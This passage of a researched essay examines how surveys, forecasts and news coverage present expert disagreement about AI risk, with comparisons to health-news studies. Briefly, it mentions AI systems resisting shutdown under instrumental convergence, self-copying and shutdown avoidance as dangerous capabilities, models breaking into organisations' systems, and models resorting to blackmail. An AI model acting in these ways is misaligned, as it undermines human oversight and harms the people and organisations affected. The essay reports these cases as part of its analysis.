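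Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to only part of the survey. The three questions in the table above do not require respondents to assume that such machines will exist. A separate question about AI's long-run effects does, and the median probability it produced for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%.

Grace's best defence against the concern that worried researchers were much keener to respond is that the median doesn't fall when the people most interested in the subject are left out. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. About 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey, so very few people gave up when they reached the questions about extinction.

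Some sceptics, like Dietterich, do decline the survey because of their opinions. Grace estimates from a tiny follow-up poll that this might explain up to a tenth of refusals. At a full tenth, these sceptics would make up about 8.5% of everyone invited. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If all of these sceptics would have put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, about 53% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%, just enough to keep the median at 5% or above.

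Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would ignore the survey invitation. She seems to have been right. Grace and colleagues write in the journal version of the 2023 paper that most groups responded at similar rates, but they report in the preprint that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average, and researchers in industry only 61% as likely. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on it. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and a sample that included them might well have ranked the risks differently.

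Grace is right that AI Impacts' survey had a higher response rate than the London survey, but she exaggerates the gap. She compares 15% for AI Impacts with 4% for London, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for London. The two London figures are compatible because 7.6% is the share of invited people who started the survey and 4% is the share whose answers the team analysed. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who gave any response and leaves out addresses that didn't work. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for London.

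Her answer on funding is less convincing. She argues that money for such surveys is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone. That answers the suspicion that it shaped results to keep its donors, but a funder and a researcher who share an outlook may choose the same questions without any pressure.

### Should anyone ask for a probability?

Even when both surveys are reported in full, a disagreement about method remains. O'Donovan and colleagues reject asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They think the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for people who see the risks in other terms. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the question carefully before giving a number.

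The criticism that probabilities hide disagreement is only partly fair. Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers, which was wide. The middle half of answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points, and it was mostly headline writers who reduced this to 5%. Answers to an open question also leave out information, since someone who names misinformation as their greatest worry hasn't given their view of extinction.

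A better reason to distrust the answers is that they change with the wording. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 percentage points higher than those asked the general question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and by a rough calculation from its published figures, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. In the 2024 survey, respondents also gave dates 56 years apart for two milestones that sound almost the same. They expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected every occupation to be automatable only by 2098.

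Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and should be treated as rough estimates. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, people often assumed that nobody who worked in AI took extinction seriously, and the survey showed they were wrong. Second, governments have to guess, because any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on some view of the risk. The stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials.

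Her first argument is strong, and it doesn't require the 5% to be accurate. If most respondents had thought the idea absurd, many more would have written zero. Her second argument depends more on the figure's accuracy, because a government might respond quite differently to a risk of 5% and a risk of one in a million.

Grace discusses another study, in which college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated extinction risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that a person who means one in a million would be unlikely to type 5%. She may be right, but the graduates' answers suggest that some people have no settled number in mind until asked. AI Impacts could test whether AI researchers respond differently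 by showing the lightning example to a random half of its next respondents.

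## What experts still disagree about when findings are stated in full

Experts still disagree on some questions about AI even when the evidence is stated in full. They can agree about what every study found and still expect very different futures.

One way to identify a real disagreement is to bring both sides together, give them the same evidence and definitions, and measure how much closer their views become. Any differences that disappear were probably due to missing information or loose wording. Those that remain may be real, but people also keep their views when they haven't listened, so somebody has to check that each side can explain the other's case.

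### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran something close to this test in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 2024). Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

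For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts.

| Group | Members | Median time spent | Median risk before | Median risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 11 specialists | 31 hours | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the concerned group's estimate and the sceptics' shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but this overstates how persuasive the project was. The concerned group's estimate was still about 167 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, and many participants did not attribute their change of mind to arguments they heard during the project.

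Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two groups had not talked past each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of their post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could close more.

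Theoretical arguments did little to persuade the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. In 2026, three years after they made their forecasts, AI models broke into real organisations' systems, which is closer to the kind of demonstration they described. We can't tell from the published results whether the break-ins changed their minds.

The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Both also thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% and 88%). But their median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future were far apart, at 2045 for the concerned group and 2450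 for the sceptics.

Experts who agree about the danger over the next thousand years still disagree about the danger this century. Someone who expects it to be spread over ten centuries has good reason to want different policies from someone who expects most of it before 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining gap to different expectations about how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

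The concerned group put more weight on arguments with several logical steps, and readers of the post disagreed about why. One suggested that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their good predictions is a bad sign. The reply has some force, though nobody has a track record of predicting events 75 years ahead.

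Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". The FRI chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

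### Have the sceptics heard the arguments?

A simpler explanation is that many sceptical experts don't know the case they are rejecting. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. About 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey.

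Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that their beliefs tended to cluster into two views. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

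Many people held some beliefs from each set. Field's abstract reports that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results table gives 77%), and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. A person can, without contradiction, think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

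Field also asked how familiar respondents were with the ideas behind the warnings. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals because those subgoals help achieve almost any goal. For example, a system that books flights and one that designs drugs might both resist being switched off, because either would then fail at its task.

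According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So more than 37% had heard of it, because some of the 63% had heard the name. The abstract misstates what the survey measured, as a careless press release might. Not knowing the term also doesn't mean rejecting the idea, since 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI.

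Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, so Field's description of the link as strong is hard to defend. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Recruiting safety researchers from a safety fellowship would by itself produce some correlation.

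In a small related experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or a mainstream article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the warnings had a clear effect on their beliefs. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

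Field's explanation, unfamiliarity with the arguments, is harder to apply to the FRI's sceptics, who worked on the subject for eight weeks and barely changed their views. But few of them were AI specialists, so unfamiliarity may still explain some scepticism among machine-learning researchers, who cannot have rejected arguments they have never encountered. Field's most concerned respondents, however, knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, and a sceptic could use that to explain away their concern with about as much justification.

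### Normal technology and AI 2027

Disagreement is just as wide among people who know the arguments thoroughly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and both put their names to the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. LeCun has long argued that engineers can design advanced AI to stay under human control. Field reports that he considers the chance of an existential catastrophe "effectively zero", but the figure in the post cited for this is below 1%. The difference matters because the FRI's sceptics gave forecasts far below 1%, and many of them still thought those forecasts worryingly high.

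Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The report doesn't settle the question, and says experts are widely divided on how likely it is that humans will lose control of AI.

Two essays from April 2025 set out the opposing views. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean harmless or unimportant. The journalist Derek Thompson, describing their view, notes that it is also normal for a technology to create monopolies, destroy some jobs and go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators catch up.

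The other essay, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. If that happens, the group argues, any list of things AI can't do will soon be out of date.

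The two teams then ran an informal version of the test at a workshop in July 2025. Members of both spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published that November, lists 11 points on which both teams agreed. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and uses "alignment" to mean the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations.

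| Subject | What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | If it arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal | Whether it will: the *AI 2027* team thinks this more likely than not, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon |
| Benchmarks | AI could match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this would reveal about real work |
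| Alignment | It is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| Automating AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause a leap in ability or run into real-world limits |

Agreeing on a definition resolved most of the apparent disagreement in the first row. "AI is a normal technology" and "AI will be profoundly abnormal" sound like opposites until the terms are defined. Once they share a definition, both teams accept that AI is normal before strong AGI and would not be normal if strong AGI arrived soon. They still disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive soon, which a definition can't settle.

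The second row explains why new test results seldom settle the matter. One test the teams named was ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. Even the higher score doesn't clearly favor *AI 2027*, because Narayanan and Kapoor had also thought such a result possible. They don't believe that passing a test means an AI can do the corresponding job, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one trusts benchmarks less.

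Automated AI research would be a better test, because both teams' forecasts depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would still need slow feedback from the real world, such as customers adopting it and rare errors coming to light, and that no improvement in its design could remove that need. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

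### A forecast of 2050 and a forecast of 2029

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, though their dates make the dispute look more precise than it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for a similar milestone are around 2029 and 2033.

The FRI's figure comes from an April and May 2026 survey of its expert panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The other dates come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Their closest match to the FRI's milestone is what they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median for it as December 2030 and Lifland's as January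 2035. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April both dates had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Entry | FRI's expert panel | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Better than 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical job | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Other requirements | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | None |
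| Assumption | AGI arrives before 2100 | Progress is as fast as technically feasible |
| Median | 2050 | About mid-2029 and mid-2033 |

The gap is therefore roughly 17 to 21 years. It would look wider if measured from the team's more prominent forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The April medians for that milestone were mid-2028 and mid-2030, but writing software is only one of the jobs the FRI asked about.

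Some of the other differences help explain the gap. A laboratory might have a system for months before selling it, and longer before the price falls far enough. The panel could take longer still to agree. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will need five years to admit it should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. According to updates to its *Introducing LEAP*, it revised an earlier report after critics, including a forum writer called titotal, objected that it had treated predictions of what panellists would agree on as probabilities.

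Assumptions about slowdowns also matter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their forecasts leave out slowdowns such as government intervention. Their earlier documents had implied the opposite, and they admitted they hadn't thought much about the point. The FRI's panel, by contrast, was free to allow for regulation, war or a shortage of money.

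But two of the differences hide part of the gap. Matching the top experts is harder than beating 90% of professionals, so the panel would probably give a later date for Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestone. The year 2050 also depends on AGI arriving this century, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and by 2065 it is 0.8 × 75%, or 60%. The date with an even chance falls about halfway between, around 2057. (This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

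Suppose, using invented numbers, that sales, costs and the panel's agreement add five years to the AI Futures dates, and that slowdowns add another five. The dates become 2039 and 2043, about 14 to 18 years before 2057. The adjustments add up to more than a decade, but they largely cancel out, leaving a gap only about three years smaller than the one between the published medians. Expecting a very long political slowdown could explain more of the gap, but no one can know unless the panel also forecasts progress without slowdowns.

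Medians also make the two sides look further apart than they are. The FRI's figures imply that the median expert sees about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. Brendan Halstead, third author on the AI Futures updates, sees an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, so he still sees a one-in-five chance that AI won't have fully automated even software engineering by then.

One question in the FRI's survey avoids most of these problems of definition: when will an AI succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more? The expert median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. When the survey began, the record on METR's tests was 1.5 hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April that this kind of measure was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Eight hours is about 2.4 doublings from 1.5, so at that pace AI would reach it in early 2027. This is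 an extrapolation from their estimate, not a forecast they published, but it suggests that they and the panel disagree about the next few years as well as the distant future. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

The AI Futures team's reasoning shows where someone might object. In August it introduced a simple method based on uplift in coding, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, estimates that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and expects an Automated Coder when uplift reaches 20:

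5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The method gives a date of about May 2028. Its estimate of current uplift is uncertain, because a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought those figures were too low. But starting from 1.2 would delay the date by only a year. If the gain instead took 12 months to double, the date would move to late 2030, and if the doubling stopped, the method would give no date. The forecast depends mostly on the trend continuing, which people who expect bottlenecks doubt.

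News reports have also added confusion. In January, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland and colleagues objected that this story and several others had compared the year the forecasters once thought most likely with a new median, or with their model's output. A median is the date by which a forecaster sees an even chance that the event will have happened. It can be years later than the single most likely year, so the comparison exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but less than three months after the story he moved it most of the way back.

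## Whether readers meet both reports and what they conclude

The third step of the hypothesis is that readers see both reports, because conflicting reports can't confuse someone who sees only one. For example, anyone who read The Guardian's January story about the delayed AI forecast but missed the forecasters' April revision saw no contradiction. The best evidence on how often readers see both comes from medical news.

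### The second study rarely makes the paper

Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, traced the coverage of 4,723 studies that had looked for links between diseases and factors such as genes, brain measurements or habits. Each study had been included in a later meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies on one question, so they could check whether its finding had held up.

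English-language newspapers had reported 156 of the studies. Of these, 53 were the first on their question, and the meta-analyses did not confirm 35 of those. Newspapers had run 234 articles about the 35 findings. Researchers later published 398 studies that found either no significant effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Newspapers covered only one of the 398. Three newspapers reported it, and none mentioned that it contradicted the original claim, although two of them, The Globe and Mail and The Washington Post, had covered that claim ten years before.

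Only four articles told readers that a finding had not held up, and all four were about a genetic factor that seemed to make people more prone to depression after stressful events. Fifty articles had reported the discovery in 2003. Eleven failed attempts to replicate it got no coverage, and the four articles covered a 2009 meta-analysis. Newspapers kept citing the original claim well after that.

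A reader who happened to see one in ten of all these articles would have read about 23 of the 234 original stories and had roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the four corrections.

An earlier and smaller study found the same pattern for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012), in *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, took the ten ADHD studies that newspapers covered most in the 1990s. Those ten got 223 articles. The 67 related studies got 57 articles between them, and just one of the 57 reported that the original finding had weakened. (The two papers don't agree on how many articles covered a brain-scan study from 1999. One counted 37 and the other 22, using the same database.)

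The count of 398 contrary studies probably exaggerates how many real contradictions readers missed. Many were null results, which don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues also counted a first finding as unconfirmed if its effect was in the right direction but more than twice the size of the pooled effect. Their search was incomplete too, because they left out television and news agencies, looked only at the month after each study appeared, and assumed that newspapers had ignored the less prestigious journals. Even so, 234 articles against four is a very large difference.

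This weakens the hypothesis considerably. A reader who never hears about the second study goes on believing the first and has no reason to think that experts disagree. The database includes 174 first studies that found no effect, and newspapers covered none of them. If AI news follows the same pattern, reports that a model did something dangerous will outnumber reports that it didn't, and the public may end up too worried rather than too doubtful.

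### Coffee is different from genes

Newspapers treated lifestyle studies much more evenly than other research. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues separated out these studies, which are about things readers can decide for themselves, such as whether to smoke or eat red meat.

| Type of study | First studies covered | Later studies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 5 of 39 (12.8%) | 58 of 600 (9.7%) |
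| Everything else | 48 of 366 (13.1%) | 45 of 3,718 (1.2%) |

People who follow news about diet do see reports that point in different directions. Carpenter and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of American adults reported medium to high exposure to conflicting information about nutrition. That figure is compatible with the four corrections in 238 articles, because the corrections concerned a gene and the survey was about food. The survey also recorded what people thought they had seen, which could include pairs of claims that don't strictly conflict.

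Reassuring results can also make the news if they contradict something parents believe. One of the ten studies on Gonon and colleagues' list found that neither sugar nor the sweetener aspartame affected children's behaviour. Twenty-four articles covered that study, and another 16 covered a later meta-analysis with the same finding.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI safety findings. Like the gene studies, they often concern things a reader can't do much about personally, such as an AI system that escapes human control. On the other hand, reporters return to the same few AI companies every week. Anthropic's follow-up announcement that its newer models no longer resorted to blackmail got plenty of attention, perhaps because it came with a theory about evil robots in fiction. RAND's null result on biological weapons also got some coverage. But we can't tell from examples like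 these how often follow-ups go unreported, because people only notice the pairs in which both reports got attention.

Readers who see both reports may not notice a conflict. Carpenter and colleagues point out that "coffee is good for your heart" obviously conflicts with "coffee is bad for your heart", but people may treat a claim that coffee is bad and a claim that it is bad above one cup a day as the same advice. They also expect people to notice conflicts less when the subject doesn't affect them, such as coffee for someone who never drinks it. They suggest that a conflict may matter less when the reports are further apart in time. RAND's two titles about biological weapons were almost two years apart, and few people outside the field would have remembered the first.

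### Two sides in one story

Readers can also encounter a disagreement without seeing two studies, because reporters often ask a critic to comment. Everyone who finishes such a story sees both sides. Two examples are Scientific American's article on the AI Impacts survey and Axios' article on the intelligence explosion, which has a "Reality check" near the end.

Quoting two sides is sensible and can restore a condition that the headline dropped, but one quotation from each side looks the same whether experts divide evenly or 97 to 3. This is a serious problem in coverage of subjects like climate change, where nearly all specialists agree, and a smaller one in coverage of AI risk, where experts are divided.

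A pair of quotations can still mislead readers about what is in dispute. Someone skimming Scientific American's article could easily conclude that the critics were disputing the danger, when most objected to the survey's methods. So quoting both sides probably does more than follow-up coverage to make experts look divided, though this is a guess without a count of AI stories.

### What people conclude when sources disagree

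Koehler and Pennycook (2019), in *How the public, and scientists, perceive advancement of knowledge*, asked people who had read about pairs of very similar studies whether we know more, less, or the same after two studies disagree. They were testing the idea that conflicting results leave people feeling that science has taught them nothing new. That feeling is often wrong. The RAND and OpenAI trials, for example, seemed to disagree about whether chatbots help with biological weapons, but we can learn more about the possible size of the benefit from both together than from either alone.

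People may also think less of the sources. The first experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty* separated this reaction from ordinary dislike of vague information. One hundred adults in Britain and the United States read what two bloggers said about choices such as whether to buy a new medicine. Some participants read the same vague estimate from both bloggers, that between 30% and 70% of patients improved. The rest read an estimate of 30% from one blogger and 70% from the other. The range was the same for both groups, but those who saw a disagreement rated the bloggers as less credible and had weaker preferences for the options. In a later experiment, offsetting the loss of credibility reduced the effect on preferences.

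By the same logic, one AI researcher who says "somewhere between 1% and 20%" might keep more of the audience's trust than two researchers, one who says 1% and another who says 20%. Bloggers are a poor substitute for scientists, though, because readers have no particular reason to trust a blogger and may give up on one more easily.

One of these experiments followed people for longer than the others. Rothman, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*, randomly assigned 2,716 Americans to read health news and social media posts either with or without scientific conflict. The material covered six topics, including breast cancer screening and carbohydrates, and participants saw it twice within a month (University of Minnesota, *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people’s receptivity to messages*, 2021). At least a week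 later, all participants judged advertisements for behaviours that hardly any scientists dispute, such as exercise and eating vegetables. Those who had read about conflict resisted the advertisements more and thought less of the behaviours advertised.

Rothman and colleagues attribute this mostly to "backlash", a general irritation with health advice and research. That explanation is less certain than the rest, because they assigned people to read about conflict but could not assign them to feel irritated. If the irritation spreads beyond health, which the experiment didn't test, years of headlines about diet may lead some people to distrust warnings about AI even if they haven't read two conflicting reports about it. The experiment also measured reactions to advertisements, which may not predict what people eat.

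The evidence is weaker for effects on behaviour. In *Cascade of confusion*, Jesch (2023) investigated why surveys kept finding these effects and experiments often didn't. In her first experiment, 200 adults read about the benefits of e-cigarettes, the risks, both, or neither. Only the group that read just about the risks stood out. It was less confused than the others, apparently because of the one-sided warning. The standard theory predicts instead that people who read both sides will be the most confused.

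Her later experiment, with 700 people, fit the theory better. Conflicting messages increased confusion, backlash and negative feelings compared with neutral ones, but only marginally reduced people's intention to follow new health advice. In her survey of another 700 people, those who reported seeing more conflicting information had, if anything, stronger intentions to follow recommendations. Jesch does not resolve the mismatch, and describes the effects on intentions as inconsistent and sometimes positive.

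A British survey, *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*, found that people who reacted more negatively to nutrition advice ate less fruit and vegetables, and that those who saw more conflicting information on television tended to be more confused. The link between backlash and diet may run the other way, though, because people who don't like vegetables may be quicker to dismiss the scientists who recommend them.

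Health research provides fair support for the fourth step of the hypothesis about AI. Conflicting reports tend to confuse people and lower their opinion of the sources, at least for a while. The evidence that this changes what people want or do is much weaker.

### Perceived conflict and trust in 5,842 Americans

A large American survey from 2022 is weaker evidence than it may appear. *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust* (Mainous, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analyses answers from 5,842 adults who rated how often health experts seem to contradict one another and how much they trusted different sources of cancer information. The table gives the share with high trust.

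| Source | Among people who see frequent conflict | Among people who see little conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Government health agencies | 61% | 82% |
| Scientists | 83% | 87% |

Trust in doctors did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The paper's main result is an odds ratio of 2.86 for trust in government agencies, after adjusting for age, income, education and a few other factors. Odds compare the number of people who trust with the number who don't. The odds of high trust are 82 to 18, or about 4.6, among people who see little conflict, and 61 to 39, or about 1.6, among those who see frequent conflict. The first odds are almost three times the second. A journalist could easily misreport this as "nearly three times as likely to trust", but 82% is only about a third more than 61%.

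The abstract also misreports trust in agencies as 65% among people who think advice often changes and 82% among those who don't. The figures in the results tables are 68% and 76%, and the 82% comes from the separate question about conflict.

None of this can establish that perceived conflict lowers trust, because Mainous and colleagues asked about both at the same time. Distrust may have come first, since someone who already dislikes a government agency will probably remember the times it contradicted somebody. A third factor, such as political views, could also produce both. The analysis did not control for political views, and the survey ran from March to November 2022, when Americans were still arguing about the pandemic.

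For AI, the difference between agencies and scientists matters more than the headline figure. People who saw frequent conflict trusted scientists only about four percentage points less. If the public thinks of AI researchers as scientists, disagreement among them might be associated with only slightly lower trust. Researchers who work for AI companies are harder to classify, and the survey had no comparable category.

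The survey also had separate questions about experts contradicting one another and experts changing their advice. When the analysis included both, only perceived conflict was clearly linked to trust. People may forgive experts more readily for changing their minds than for disagreeing. But answers to the two questions overlap a good deal, so the analysis may not separate them reliably.

### Whether an explanation helps

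If apparent contradictions do harm, restoring the missing conditions ought to undo some of it. The nearest test is *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023), an experiment with 1,604 American adults. Before reading conflicting health news, some participants read one of three short messages about how scientific discovery works: one that used an analogy, one that used testimony, or one that prepared readers for common criticisms of science. With any of the three messages, people viewed science more favorably and were less inclined to argue with the research than people who read only the conflicting news. The testimony worked slightly better than the other two.

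These messages explained why studies in general disagree, but not why two particular studies did. A reader could think well of science and still believe that the two findings she had read contradicted each other. A more direct experiment would show one group RAND's statement that chatbots "did not measurably change the risk" beside its later title about increased risk. Another group would see the same two lines with the dates and models added. Both groups would then say whether they thought the experts disagreed. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, though it would be cheap.

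Caution in the first announcement may also help. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a trial in which roughly 330 people read either a confident or a cautious announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, and later read conflicting information. Both groups were equally willing to have the vaccine after the announcement, but willingness fell further after the conflicting information among those who had read the confident version. The groups' final levels of willingness were not clearly different, so the advantage of caution was modest.

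Bath's announcement about language models was much more confident than Darmstadt's. If the vaccine result also applies here, Bath's readers will lose more confidence when a later model does something Bath called highly unlikely.

### Telling people how many experts agree

Climate researchers have tested the opposite message, that experts agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media. Before reading anything, they guessed on average that 85% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Some then read that the figure is 97%, while a control group read an unrelated message.

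The paper gives its results as Cohen's *d*, which puts differences measured on different scales into the same unit:

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. A *d* of zero means that the message made no difference to the average. The last column below converts each *d* into the share of the control group who score below the average person in the message group, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. A share of 50% would mean no effect.

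| Outcome | *d* | Control group below the average message reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message easily changed what people thought scientists believe, though some of that effect may be people repeating a number they had just read. It barely changed their own belief in climate change. It had no clear effect on their support for public action, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so an effect as large as the one on belief in climate change is still possible.

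Small effects can be useful when a message costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people. This message also worked at least as well on right-leaning people and on those who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because they had started with lower estimates of expert agreement. But the figures are discouraging for the hypothesis about AI. If correcting the belief that experts disagree hardly affects concern about the climate, then creating that belief may hardly affect concern about AI. The two effects may differ in size, though, since news that experts disagree could have more influence than news that they agree.

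Scientific agreement may persuade people partly by increasing their trust in scientists. In an experiment with 2,545 Americans, *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) found that the perceived credibility of climate scientists, especially their skill, accounted for up to about 40% of the consensus message's effect on belief. People who learn that scientists agree seem to infer that the scientists are good at their jobs. The bloggers who contradicted each other lost credibility, seemingly because readers drew the opposite inference from their disagreement.

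### Headlines about extinction

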